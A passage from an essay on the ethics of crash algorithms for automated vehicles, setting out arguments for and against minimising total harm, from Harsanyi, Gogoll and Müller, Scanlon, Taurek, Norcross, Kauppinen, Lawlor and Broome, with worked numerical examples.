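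Greaves offers a better defence. She argues that phrases like "twice as much well-being" had no settled meaning before decision theory, just as "twice the size" is unclear for a box until someone specifies length or volume. Gambles provide one way to settle the meaning, and Broome holds a similar view. The cyclist's level of 2 would then mean that the outcome is as good for the cyclist as a 20 per cent chance of level 10 and an 80 per cent chance of level 0. If all the levels in the table have this meaning, the theorem does favour braking.

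But this defence covers only numbers measured in this way. Levels taken from injury grades were not measured this way, so the theorem gives no reason to add them. Some health economists use another method, the person trade-off, to find out how many people helped in one way would balance one person helped in another. Economists who use this method assume from the start that benefits to different people add up, so a designer cannot use the resulting numbers as evidence for adding.

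Harsanyi also relied on an argument without probabilities, which the economist Marcus Fleming had published in 1952. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which one is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. Braking and edging over both leave the oncoming driver at 10, so their ranking should be the same if that driver were at 3 in both. With at least three people and some technical assumptions, separability makes overall good a sum with one term per person. This suits engineers because their planner can ignore anyone the choice does not affect. But separability does not determine what the terms are, because the sum of square roots is separable too.

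### The argument from self-interest

In a third argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone involved. In the running example, this observer's expected well-being is 22/3, or about 7.3, if the car brakes, 7 if it edges over and 6 if it crosses over. An observer who wants the highest expected well-being chooses braking.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller apply similar reasoning to real road users. Harsanyi treats ignorance of one's own position as a moral requirement that makes the observer fair. Gogoll and Müller argue that people in fact do not know where they will be in a future crash, so even selfish people have a reason to want every car to minimise harm. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out this argument in detail before criticising it.

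The argument starts from a system in which owners choose their own car's setting. Whatever the other cars do, an owner is safer in a car that puts its occupants first, so selfish owners choose that setting. Owners who would minimise harm if others did the same soon follow, because they do not want to sacrifice alone. Every car then protects its own occupants, and everyone is worse off than if all the cars had minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leads to a worse result for all. Requiring every car to minimise harm solves it. And if a person is equally likely to end up in any position in an accident, the setting with the fewest victims gives that person the best chance of escaping harm.

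*Autonomous cars*, a set of lecture slides by Pan (2022), summarises a numerical version of the argument. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in any place. An average of 1.5 people die if the cars protect their own occupants, but only 1 if they minimise harm. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. Selfish settings leave it to chance which car's occupants survive, while harm-minimising settings always save the pair. Minimising harm therefore lowers each person's risk of death from a half to a third.

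Simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest that the bargain could be attractive on real roads. Collective scoring slightly raised the risk to the automated car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users, in most cases by a larger percentage. Riders would face the added risk in their own car but benefit from the reduced risk when they encounter other cars that use collective scoring. The percentages are relative to different baseline risks, so subtracting one from the other would not give a rider's net gain.

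The argument is clearly attractive to a legislator because people can accept it without accepting utilitarianism. But it depends heavily on people having equal chances. In the two-car model, the risk of death for someone who always drives alone would rise from one half to certainty.

### A person who always cycles and a person who always drives

The same problem is more serious between cyclists and drivers. Suppose two kinds of emergency happen equally often. The first is the running example without the option of crossing over, so the car can either brake (8 units of harm to the cyclist) or edge over (5 to the cyclist and 4 to the passenger). In the second, a cyclist falls in front of the car, which can either hit the cyclist (6 units of harm to the cyclist) or steer into a barrier (3 to the passenger).

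A legislator could require one of three policies for all cars. Under occupant protection, the car brakes in the first emergency and hits the cyclist in the second. Under the smallest-total policy, it brakes in the first and steers into the barrier in the second. Under cyclist protection, it edges over in the first and steers into the barrier in the second. The table uses invented numbers to show the average harm per emergency to three people with different habits.

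| Policy for all cars | Always cycles | Always drives | Equally often in each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant protection | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Smallest total | 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Cyclist protection | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The person with equal chances does best under the smallest total, as Gogoll and Müller argue. But the person who always drives does best under occupant protection, and the person who always cycles does best under cyclist protection. If someone is the cyclist in a share *s* of their emergencies, their average harm is 7*s* under occupant protection, 1.5 + 2.5*s* under the smallest total and 3.5 − *s* under cyclist protection. The smallest total is best for them only if *s* is between 1/3 and 4/7. Different harm figures would change these limits. Including crashes between two cars could make the smallest total worthwhile for the person who always drives, who might be in either car,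 but it would not help the person who always cycles.

According to Hübner and White, Gogoll and Müller leave open whether pedestrians count or only motorists. Equal chances are more plausible if only motorists count, but a policy based on that group would ignore the people a car is most likely to injure badly.

A defender can reply that most people change roles. Drivers walk from the car park, cyclists take taxis, and children who walk to school grow up and learn to drive. Over a lifetime, many people may change roles often enough to gain from the smallest total. But occasional changes are not enough. Someone who is the cyclist in nine out of ten emergencies suffers an average harm of 3.75 under the smallest total and 2.6 under cyclist protection. People who cannot afford a car, or whose eyesight prevents them from driving, hardly change roles at all. The argument is supposed to give every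 self-interested person a reason to accept the policy, so it fails if a sizeable minority has no such reason. People's preferences also depend on their roles. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared the views of passengers, pedestrians and observers, and found that perspective strongly affected which action people wanted the car to take.

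The defender could ask the lifelong cyclist to reason as if they did not know how they travel. That may be a fair request, but it is Harsanyi's moral requirement again. The cyclist would be accepting the policy out of impartiality, even though it made them somewhat less safe, and the defender could no longer claim to have avoided moral theory.

Hübner and White add that the argument would justify too much. It resembles the case for the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival would improve, yet almost everyone finds the lottery unacceptable. In traffic, the same reasoning would allow a car to drive into a roadside café if that meant fewer deaths. Gogoll and Müller cannot easily exempt the customers, because a person is as likely to be in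 that position as in any other. Hübner and White would minimise harm among the people already involved in the crash and give special protection to those who are not.

Self-interest better supports a different conclusion, that automated cars should replace human drivers if the cars are safer. The philosopher Patrick Lin worries that halving the 32,000 annual US road deaths might mean saving 20,000 people while causing 4,000 new deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answer that a person's interest depends on their risk when the decision is made, not on whether they later become a victim. A seat belt is in a driver's interest even if it later traps that driver in a burning car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that their answer fails if an identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*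 (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double.

Lowering everyone's risk is not a reason to choose the policy with the smallest total harm over other policies that also lower everyone's risk. Suppose that with human drivers the average harm per emergency was 8 for the person who always cycles and 5 for the person who always drives. All three policies in the table give both people lower averages, so both have a reason to welcome automated cars under any of them.

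Germany's Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving used a similar argument in 2017. It said that programming cars to minimise the number of victims was like compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A member of the commission, interviewed for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, likewise distinguished such general programming from deciding to sacrifice known people. But the commission thought the programming could be justified only if it reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure".

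Read strictly, this condition excludes the smallest-total policy in the example, which cuts the cyclist's harm by 50 per cent and the driver's by 70 per cent. It would allow a policy that left the cyclist's harm at 4 and the driver's at 2.5, although that is worse for the driver and no better for the cyclist. A looser reading, which requires only that everyone's risk fall by some amount, avoids this problem, but all three policies satisfy it.

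## Where the smallest total distributes harm unfairly

The German commission's condition concerned how road users share the benefit of automated driving, which a total does not show. Critics of the smallest-total rule have devised a series of cases around such omissions. In some, the harm falls too heavily on one person, and a designer could respond by weighting harms differently. In others, the figures leave out something else, such as who caused the danger, and reweighting would not help.

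### One person bears the whole loss

In the running example, the rule puts all 8 units of harm on the cyclist to keep the total one unit lower. If edging over caused 4 units of harm to the cyclist and 4.1 to the passenger, the car would still put all 8 units on the cyclist to save a tenth of a unit.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known explanation of this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A sensible person accepts a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers the operation also benefits from it. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this distinction the separateness of persons. If the cyclist and the passenger were the same person, it would make sense to take 8 units of harm instead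 of 9, but they are different people, and the cyclist gains nothing from the passenger's escape.

A utilitarian can answer that the passenger is in the same position, losing 4 units if the car edges over and getting nothing from the cyclist's gain of 3. Someone goes uncompensated either way, so the fact that people are separate does not settle whom the car should protect. Comparing the two losses instead of adding them doesn't help the cyclist either, because the passenger's loss of 4 is still larger than the cyclist's loss of 3.

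This is a strong reply to the argument from separateness, but the cyclist has a better complaint. Braking leaves the cyclist at 2, whereas edging over leaves the passenger at 6, and many people think that a loss matters more when it takes someone as low as 2. The scale already records how bad it is to be at 2, as the utilitarian will point out, but it doesn't settle whether a unit of well-being matters more morally for a person at 2 than for a person at 6. People who give priority to the worse off, or who value equality, think that it can. A later section compares their views.

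### Small harms to many people

Suppose a fleet's software brakes hard whenever the sensors pick up a faint sign of a cyclist. Out of every 1,000 such stops, 999 are false alarms and one saves a cyclist from 8 units of harm. Each stop gives the car's passenger a stiff neck for the evening, which counts as 0.01 units. The stiff necks add up to 10 units, so a designer who minimizes total harm would switch this braking off and accept the crash.

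A case in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the same structure. Equipment has fallen on Jones at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If the viewers' annoyance adds up, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones there until the match is over. Hart points out that adding up all harms has such results "even if the small costs were fleeting itches". Scanlon would compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious. Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) had similarly argued that however many people have a minor headache, their headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

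In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends a conclusion most people resist, that enough headaches are worse than a death. He argues that one death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations, that those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every comparison holds, and if "better than" carries over from one to the next, one death is less bad than some finite number of headaches. To reject one of the comparisons, a critic has to name a harm so bad that no number of slightly milder ones could outweigh it. Death is the obvious candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible.

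The paper also argues from speed limits. A national limit of 50 mph in the United States would save many lives and the main loss would be convenience, yet most people do not think the government has to impose one. Norcross considers what might make these deaths acceptable when killing someone to cure headaches is not. The victims of fast traffic did not all agree to the risk or benefit from it, since they include children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra pollution. Raising a speed limit only lets people die, but this does not justify the deaths either, because it would matter only if killing one person were worse than letting any number of people die.

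This argument is awkward for anyone who objects to the stiff necks, because setting a speed limit is much the same kind of decision as setting a braking threshold. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that the chain depends on a false assumption and that the analogy is dubious. The chain could fail even if every harm has some milder harm that can outweigh it, because the steps might keep shrinking, from a harm of 8 to 7.5, 7.25 and 7.125, without ever getting below 7. With real injuries, though, a modest number of steps would probably reach the headache.

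The analogy looks weaker because people who accept a higher speed limit may be thinking of each traveller, who takes a tiny extra risk for a shorter journey. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) turns this thought into a further argument. His first premise is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. His second is that the five million running this risk is better than all of them having a headache for a day. He concludes that one death is better than five million headaches. The second premise is plausible as advice to each person. Whether it also holds for the group, when about five of its members will die, depends on how to value risks, which a later section discusses.

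Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes a middle view that allows some adding, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it, and the right choice satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) explains the cut-off in terms of sympathy. A person who faces paraplegia can still ask for sympathy when someone else's life is at stake, but a person who faces a headache cannot.

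On this view, the stiff necks don't count, and the fleet keeps braking. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* adopts a rough version of this view for traffic. If a driver has to choose between permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and starting a rock slide that destroys a thousand people's parked cars, the driver should start the rock slide.

The middle view has trouble with consistency. Suppose that one manoeuvre would kill one person, another would paralyse fifty, and a third would break 5,000 legs, and that a broken leg is serious enough to count against paralysis but not against death. On this view, a car choosing between any two of these options should kill one person rather than paralyse fifty, paralyse fifty rather than break 5,000 legs, and break 5,000 legs rather than kill one person. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*,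 argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this circular pattern creates, while Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against related charges of inconsistency. A planner that gives each path a fixed score and picks the lowest cannot reproduce the pattern, because the first score would have to be lower than the second, the second lower than the third, and the third lower than the first.

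An engineer could still borrow Scanlon's basic idea. In an emergency, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues drops its comfort term, so minor complaints cannot outweigh serious ones. But in ordinary driving it keeps that term and so calculates the kind of sum Scanlon objects to.

### Five people or one

The brakes of an automated lorry fail on a hill. If it stays in its lane it will kill five cyclists, and if it changes lanes it will kill one. If each death counts as a loss of 10, the totals are 50 and 10, so the rule requires the lorry to change lanes. Few people would object, but Taurek denies that the five deaths are a worse outcome than the one.

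Taurek's own example involves a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. If the drug belongs to David, he may keep it, because his life matters more to him than theirs do. If it belongs to a friend of David's, Taurek thinks the friend may give it to him for the same reason. He argues that a real duty to save the five would not disappear just because the owner liked David, so there is no such duty. When told that five deaths would be worse, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. An owner with no favourite should therefore toss a coin to give all six an even chance, and Taurek would do the same if there were fifty on the other side.

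The step from David to the friend is doubtful. David may refuse to give up his life because it is his own, but it does not follow that other people may act as if it were theirs. Taurek accepts that, by his reasoning, a third party may save one person's arm and let another person die. Friendship might excuse such a choice, but a manufacturer or regulator has no comparable excuse for favouring one road user.

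That rules out favouritism but not tossing a coin. The best argument against the coin toss doesn't add one person's loss to another's. Suppose the lorry can hit either David or another cyclist, Anna, and that the two deaths would be equally bad. If Ben is next to Anna, hitting both of them is worse than hitting Anna alone, since it is worse for Ben and no better for anyone. It is therefore also worse than hitting David. Taurek could still reject this argument by denying that any two people's deaths are "equally bad" in the sense it needs. On his view, neither death is worse than the other, and adding a victim to one side need not make that outcome worse than the other.

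This position is coherent, but following it would cause more deaths. Ten such emergencies cause ten deaths if the lorry always hits the one cyclist, but thirty on average if it tosses a coin each time. Cohen writes in *Don't Count on Taurek* that even many philosophers who reject utilitarianism think scepticism about numbers goes too far. Of all the cases in this section, this one is the weakest objection to the smallest-total rule. The treatment of risk covers other possible uses of lotteries.

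### The rider with the helmet

In an example of Goodall's, an automated car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would cause 4 units of harm to the rider with the helmet or 7 to the rider without one. A car that minimizes total harm will hit the rider with the helmet every time this choice arises. The rider who took a sensible precaution is hit because of it, and the other rider benefits.

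A utilitarian might answer that this applies the rule too narrowly, because a policy must also account for riders who may stop wearing helmets once they learn that cars aim at them. Suppose cars face this choice 100 times a year. A car that ignored helmets and chose at random would cause 5.5 units of harm on average, so aiming at the helmeted rider reduces harm by 1.5 units each time, or 150 a year. If motorcyclists also have 10,000 ordinary crashes a year, and a helmet prevents 3 units of harm in each, a fall in helmet use of half a percentage point would cancel that reduction.

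But riders have little reason to react this way. With these figures, ordinary crashes are a hundred times as common as the dilemma, so a rider who thinks only of their own safety will keep the helmet on. The utilitarian reply works only if riders misjudge the risk or leave their helmets at home in protest. If they do neither, the car must still hit the careful rider to minimise total harm, and the lack of any effect on behaviour does not make this policy fairer.

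Goodall suggests that a car's software should perhaps leave some information out of its decisions. A planner with no information about helmets would treat the two riders alike, but total harm would rise by 1.5 units per dilemma. Vehicle size is harder to leave out, because a planner needs it to predict harm at all. An automated car travelling between a large lorry and a small car can reduce total expected harm by keeping closer to the small car, because a collision with the lorry would be more severe. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from lorry drivers to people in small cars, none of whom agreed to it.

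### Who created the danger

Kauppinen describes three students, Tom, Dick and Harry, who race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop in time. She can hit the three of them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch. If everyone who is hit would die, the total is 30 for hitting the students and 10 for hitting Sven, so under the rule she should steer towards Sven.

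In a second case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed route. They reasonably believe that there is no traffic and jump over a barrier in front of a car. The driver must again hit either the three or a single pedestrian. Kauppinen thinks that the driver should steer towards the one person in this case but not in the first, even though the numbers are the same. The students, unlike the runners, are responsible for the fact that someone has to be hurt.

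For Kauppinen, a person is responsible in this sense if they acted voluntarily, could have known that they might create a dangerous situation, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. Someone who meets these conditions becomes liable to harm, which means that directing the harm towards them does not violate their rights, even if they do not deserve it. The students are just having fun, but it would be unfair for Sven to die as a result. The duty to direct harm towards the liable person is presumptive, so other considerations can outweigh it.

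Utilitarians can also argue from incentives, as Kauppinen sketches in a note. If people absorbed a moral code that ignored responsibility, they would have less reason to avoid creating danger, and more people would come to harm. This is plausible for habits such as jumping red lights. It gives little support for protecting Sven, because three drunk students who are not deterred by the truck itself are unlikely to think about how its driver or software will distribute the harm. Protecting Sven means two more deaths each time, and the policy would have to prevent at least that many elsewhere.

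In practice, a car cannot tell the students from the runners. Ricky can guess from their appearance and the time of year. A car would have to judge what strangers knew and intended, which Kauppinen regards as impossible for current and near-future vehicles. One response is to accept some injustice in return for fewer deaths. Another is to require a human driver in places where such judgements matter, although this would probably increase accidents. A later section covers planners that include responsibility as a term in the cost function.

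One part of Kauppinen's theory can be applied without knowing anyone's state of mind. Kauppinen argues that anyone who chooses to travel by automated car knows that it might endanger others, and so is liable to a small degree. On this view, if a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or fall into a ravine with its user, the software should by default direct the larger share of the risk to the user. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that such a user did nothing different from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that this shows only that the user is not to blame, whereas liability concerns who should bear unavoidable harm. The answer is reasonable, but it makes it very easy to become liable, since even people who have no other way of getting to work know that cars can fail.

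### People on the pavement

Hübner and White want special protection for people not involved in a crash, and they offer two ways to decide who counts as involved. The choice between them matters in the running example.

The first reading concerns rights. Philippa Foot distinguished the duty not to injure people from the weaker duty to help them. On this reading, a person is uninvolved if they would be unaffected when the car takes no special action, and the car may not injure them to rescue somebody else. If "no special action" means braking in lane, the oncoming driver is uninvolved. Taken literally, the definition also makes the passenger uninvolved, so the car may not edge over. The reading depends heavily on what counts as "no special action". Hübner and White acknowledge that Foot might reject it for cars, since steering and braking are both actions by the car.

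The second reading is based on what people can reasonably expect. Someone in a café has not entered traffic, does not benefit from the cars and has every reason to feel safe, so they have a stronger claim not to be hit than someone on the road. On this reading, the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver have all accepted the ordinary risks of the road, so the car should minimise total harm among them. Both readings favour braking in the original example. But if edging over harmed the passenger by only 2 units, the total harm from edging over would be 7. The car should then edge over on the second reading but still brake on the first.

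In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović (2024) argues that justice requires those who benefit more from an arrangement to bear more of its burdens. A mandatory setting that only counts lives treats passengers and pedestrians as equals, although passengers benefit far more from automated driving. Bracanović also opposes settings that grade people by their personal features, because they would be discriminatory, and hopes for technology that makes both kinds of setting unnecessary.

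Lawlor (2021) proposes a simpler rule in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A car should brake and stay in its lane unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. In the main example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs and reaches the far lane safely. Five follow too late and are still in the car's path, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. Either swerve would cause the same total harm, yet swerving onto the pavement seems clearly worse. In contrast, if a runaway trolley could turn onto either of two side tracks with one person on each, nobody would see a difference between the two choices.

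Lawlor explains the difference using the idea of safe spaces, such as pavements, crossings and traffic islands, which cars may not enter if doing so would endanger someone. More broadly, people are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. This broader definition also protects the first runner, who judged the gap correctly and would have been unhurt if the others had not followed. The car needs to detect only where people are, not who is at fault, which avoids a problem for responsibility-based views. If a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light, the motorcyclist is at fault but the passenger is not. Lawlor would have the car brake and hit the motorcycle rather than swerve into a cyclist in the cycle lane.

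The rule is much harder to accept when the risks are very unequal. Lawlor considers a truck that appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays on course, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each of the five would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves. Lawlor would still forbid the swerve, just as a surgeon may not impose a 1 per cent risk of death on a healthy visitor to save five patients.

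A ratio of 180 to 1 is a lot to accept for the sake of the constraint. Cars also impose small risks on people on the pavement whenever they pass, so the rule needs an exemption for negligible risks. Lawlor includes one but says only that a negligible risk of death is far below 1 per cent. A planner would need a specific figure, and much of the rule's effect would depend on it.

The utilitarian reply is stronger here than in the helmet case. Lawlor points out that if cars never swerve onto the pavement, people who stay there have more control over their own safety and more reason to be careful, so the roads might even be safer overall. Everybody knows where the pavement is, and the rule could affect how people behave every day. A utilitarian could therefore forbid cars to swerve onto pavements in nearly all circumstances, but would have to allow it whenever the expected gain was large enough,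 as it surely is at 180 to 1. Hübner and White do not have in mind a right that a large enough total can override.

These critics of the smallest total also disagree with one another. Lawlor treats the car as a safe space for its passenger, who should not have to go over a cliff to save five pedestrians who have run into the road. For Lawlor, it makes no difference whether the pedestrians were careless or got there by accident. Kauppinen's principles would instead favor the pedestrians if a gust of wind had blown them into the road, because the passenger chose to travel by car and the pedestrians did nothing to create the danger.

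### Which failures a weighting can repair

A weighting turns a list of well-being levels into a score. If two choices involve the same lists, a planner must resolve them in the same way, whichever weighting its designer picked. So if people judge two such choices differently, no weighting can match both judgments.

Kauppinen's students and marathon runners, Lawlor's two swerves and the helmet case all fail this test. Suppose both motorcyclists wore helmets, but the car would hit one of them more slowly, so that the harms were again 4 and 7. Hitting the rider who would suffer less now seems quite acceptable. Giving extra weight to the worse off would make the problem in the original case worse. If hit, the rider with the helmet would end at 6 and the rider without it at 3, so maximin and every other rule that favours the worse off agree with the plain total that the car should hit the rider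 with the helmet.

Taurek objects to combining different people's losses at all, and a weighted sum still combines them. Five deaths remain five times as bad as one, because each victim loses the same amount of welfare and gets the same weight. Maximin rates the two outcomes as equal, since the lowest welfare level is 0 in both. But this is hardly a point in its favour, and it doesn't give each person an equal chance.

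A weighting can solve the problem of concentrated loss. For example, the sum of square roots from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem ranks edging over higher than braking because it gives more weight to the cyclist, whose welfare is low.

A weighting protects the cyclist against only a limited number of stiff necks. Under the plain total, 800 stiff necks are as bad as the cyclist's 8 units of harm. Under the square-root rule it takes about 1,105, so the fleet in the example would keep braking at 1,000 but not at 1,200. A steeper weighting raises the limit, but with the cyclist at 2, a weighted sum always has one, and Scanlon's objection is that there should be none. Maximin has no limit, but it would also protect the cyclist even if that meant a thousand broken legs, provided that everyone with a broken leg ended up above 2.

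To address the remaining failures, a designer can discard paths that cross an occupied pavement before the planner scores any, much as the Munich planner first sorts its candidates by validity, and can leave helmets out of the harm model. These measures don't determine which of the remaining paths to choose. In the running example, all three people are on the road, none of them is at fault and helmets play no part, so the choice between braking and edging over still depends on how to value the two distributions of harm.

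## How Broome values a distribution

Braking leaves the three people at (2, 10, 10), and edging over leaves them at (5, 6, 10). In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) compares lists like these using a method he adapted from utility theory, which economists built to describe people's preferences. He applies it to what he calls the structure of good, meaning how separate goods combine into an overall good. The result is again a sum, but he includes more in a person's good than the levels in the running example do, so his sum need not favour braking.

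### From a list to a formula

Broome first ranks the lists by which is better overall, then looks for a value function, a formula that gives better lists higher numbers. The ranking comes first because it contains the moral judgement, and many formulas can record the same ranking. For example, the totals 22, 21 and 18 put the three manoeuvres in the same order as their squares, 484, 441 and 324. As long as outcomes are certain, a designer who used the squares would get the same driving, and could not conclude from the wider gaps that braking had become much better.

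Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that no value function represents the leximin ranking. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on up the list. If levels can take any value, a planner could follow leximin by sorting and comparing lists, but not by giving each path a single score.

In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) advises philosophers to think comparatively and gives Epicurus as an example of someone who failed to. Epicurus argued that death does no harm because the dead have no bad sensations. Broome answers that even if only sensations matter, dying is worse than living on for anyone whose remaining life would contain more good sensations than bad. A planner that scored only the pain of a crash would make the same mistake and rate an instant death as harmless. The running example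 avoids this by defining harm as a loss of well-being.

*Lessons from economics* also sets out conditions that a ranking might meet. A list should get better when one person gains and nobody loses, and it should stay equally good when two people swap levels. The plain total meets both but fails a third, the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. Moving 3 units from the passenger to the cyclist would turn (2, 10, 10) into (5, 7, 10). The second list is better under this condition, although both add up to 22. Edging over gives (5, 6, 10), which is the same transfer with one unit lost. Someone who accepts the condition still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

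### People, times and states of nature

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's summary, *Weighing Goods* locates goods in three dimensions: people, times and states of nature. A state of nature is one way the unknown facts might turn out, such as ice under the car's front wheels. One piece of good might be the cyclist's well-being next March if the road turns out to be icy. The table of manoeuvres shows only the dimension of people, because each level in it already combines the times in a person's life and the example has only one state.

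A designer can value these pieces one at a time only if separability holds, which was the premise in Fleming's argument that a ranking should not depend on how unaffected people are doing. The plain total satisfies this premise. Broome contrasts it with a formula that multiplies people's levels in pairs and adds the products. The table applies this formula to the two manoeuvres, first with the oncoming driver's level at 10 and then at 3.

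| Oncoming driver's level | Brake in lane | Edge over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2×10 + 2×10 + 10×10 = 140 | 5×6 + 5×10 + 6×10 = 140 |
| 3 | 2×10 + 2×3 + 10×3 = 56 | 5×6 + 5×3 + 6×3 = 63 |

The manoeuvres tie when the driver's level is 10, and edging over wins when it is 3. A designer using this formula would have to know how well off the driver is, even though neither manoeuvre affects the driver. The formula multiplies the driver's level by the sum of the other two levels. That sum is higher under braking, so braking does better when the driver is well off.

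Separability between people leads to a sum with one term per person, as in Fleming's argument. Separability between times would similarly justify adding up quality-adjusted life-years, but Broome is inclined to reject it. Someone may think it matters more that a person's twenties go well if their childhood was unhappy, in which case the value of the life is not a sum over its years. A designer who scores a lasting injury by adding up the bad years therefore makes a disputable assumption even before comparing different people.

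### Betterness instead of preference

Harsanyi's theorem gives the main argument for separability between people. Harsanyi stated it in terms of people's preferences. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, reinterpreted it in terms of good, so that its premises concern which prospects are better for each person and which are better overall. The proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, set out earlier, follows Broome's interpretation.

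Broome shows why the change matters with a story about farmers in a valley. A great flood will ruin the farms on one side of the river. The government can prevent it with tax-funded works, which would leave every farmer modestly prosperous. Without the works, half the farmers will be ruined and the others will grow rich because they have fewer competitors. Every farmer optimistically expects the flood to hit the other side, so they all prefer to go without the works. Broome asks the reader to imagine ruin so dire that the works are clearly the better option. Every farmer then prefers the worse option, but none has reasoned badly, because the flood is a one-off event with no objectively correct probability for them to get wrong.

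Surveys of road users could mislead a manufacturer in the same way. If passengers and cyclists think serious crashes happen only to other people, they might all prefer a setting that saves a minute per journey but makes crashes worse. Their agreement would not show that the setting was good for them.

For this reason Broome rejects the usual Pareto principle, by which an option is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. He calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it derives what is good from what people prefer. He replaces it with the principle of personal good, which concerns what is better for people rather than what they prefer. This is his name for the ex ante Pareto premise in Harsanyi's theorem. He still thinks that people's preferences can determine what should happen in a democracy. He is inclined to think that the government should not build the flood works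 if all the farmers oppose them, even though building them would be better. A public vote could likewise decide which setting the law requires, but it would not determine which setting is best.

The theorem is only about goodness. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Weighing Lives*, a later book by Broome, he does not think the goodness of a state of affairs is the only thing that determines what we ought to do. A designer could accept his ranking of the three manoeuvres and still keep a rule against driving onto pavements.

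### What the theorem says about equality

Broome's name for the reinterpreted result is the interpersonal addition theorem. For a fixed group of people, and with impartiality added, it says that the value of a list has the form

*V* = *u*(*w*₁) + *u*(*w*₂) + *u*(*w*₃) + …

where *w* is a person's level of well-being and *u* turns it into utility. The same *u* applies to one person's gambles, as noted earlier.

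If *u* is the square root, one person at 2 and another at 10 are as good overall as two people at 5.24. Dividing the same total equally would put both at 6, so the inequality is as bad as each person losing 0.76 units from that level. By the same formula, an even chance of ending at 2 or 10 is as good for one person as a guaranteed 5.24, so the risk is also as bad as losing 0.76 units from 6. In *General and Personal Good*, Broome (2015) uses this match to connect priority for the worse off with risk aversion, and utilitarianism with risk neutrality. He finds the match remarkable, since sharing between people raises questions of fairness that one person's gamble does not.

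The theorem alone does not determine whether *u* is curved, which would give equality value, or straight, which would make *V* the plain total (see the discussion of Bernoulli's hypothesis). That depends on what it means for one amount of well-being to be larger than another. Broome suggests that the larger amount is the one that counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. People weigh amounts when they consider gambles, for example. If a certain outcome is better for the cyclist than an even gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, we might infer that the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

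Broome considers this inference weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse only because risk is bad. But under the theorem, the same utilities also determine how the cyclist's gains weigh against the passenger's losses. Broome (1992) extends the argument to time: if the good of a life is composed of the good at each moment in a similar way, the same utilities also determine how the good at one moment weighs against the good at another. If the same utilities determine the weights in all three settings, it is natural to treat them as amounts of well-being. Utility then measures well-being, *u* is straight, and the theorem supports the plain total. Broome presents this conclusion as plausible, not proved.

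### Unfairness as a harm to the cyclist

Broome argues that a cyclist who bears the whole loss suffers unfairness as well as injury, so the cyclist's own good is lower than the table shows. This lets him count the unfairness in total welfare, which otherwise seems to give no weight to one person bearing the whole loss.

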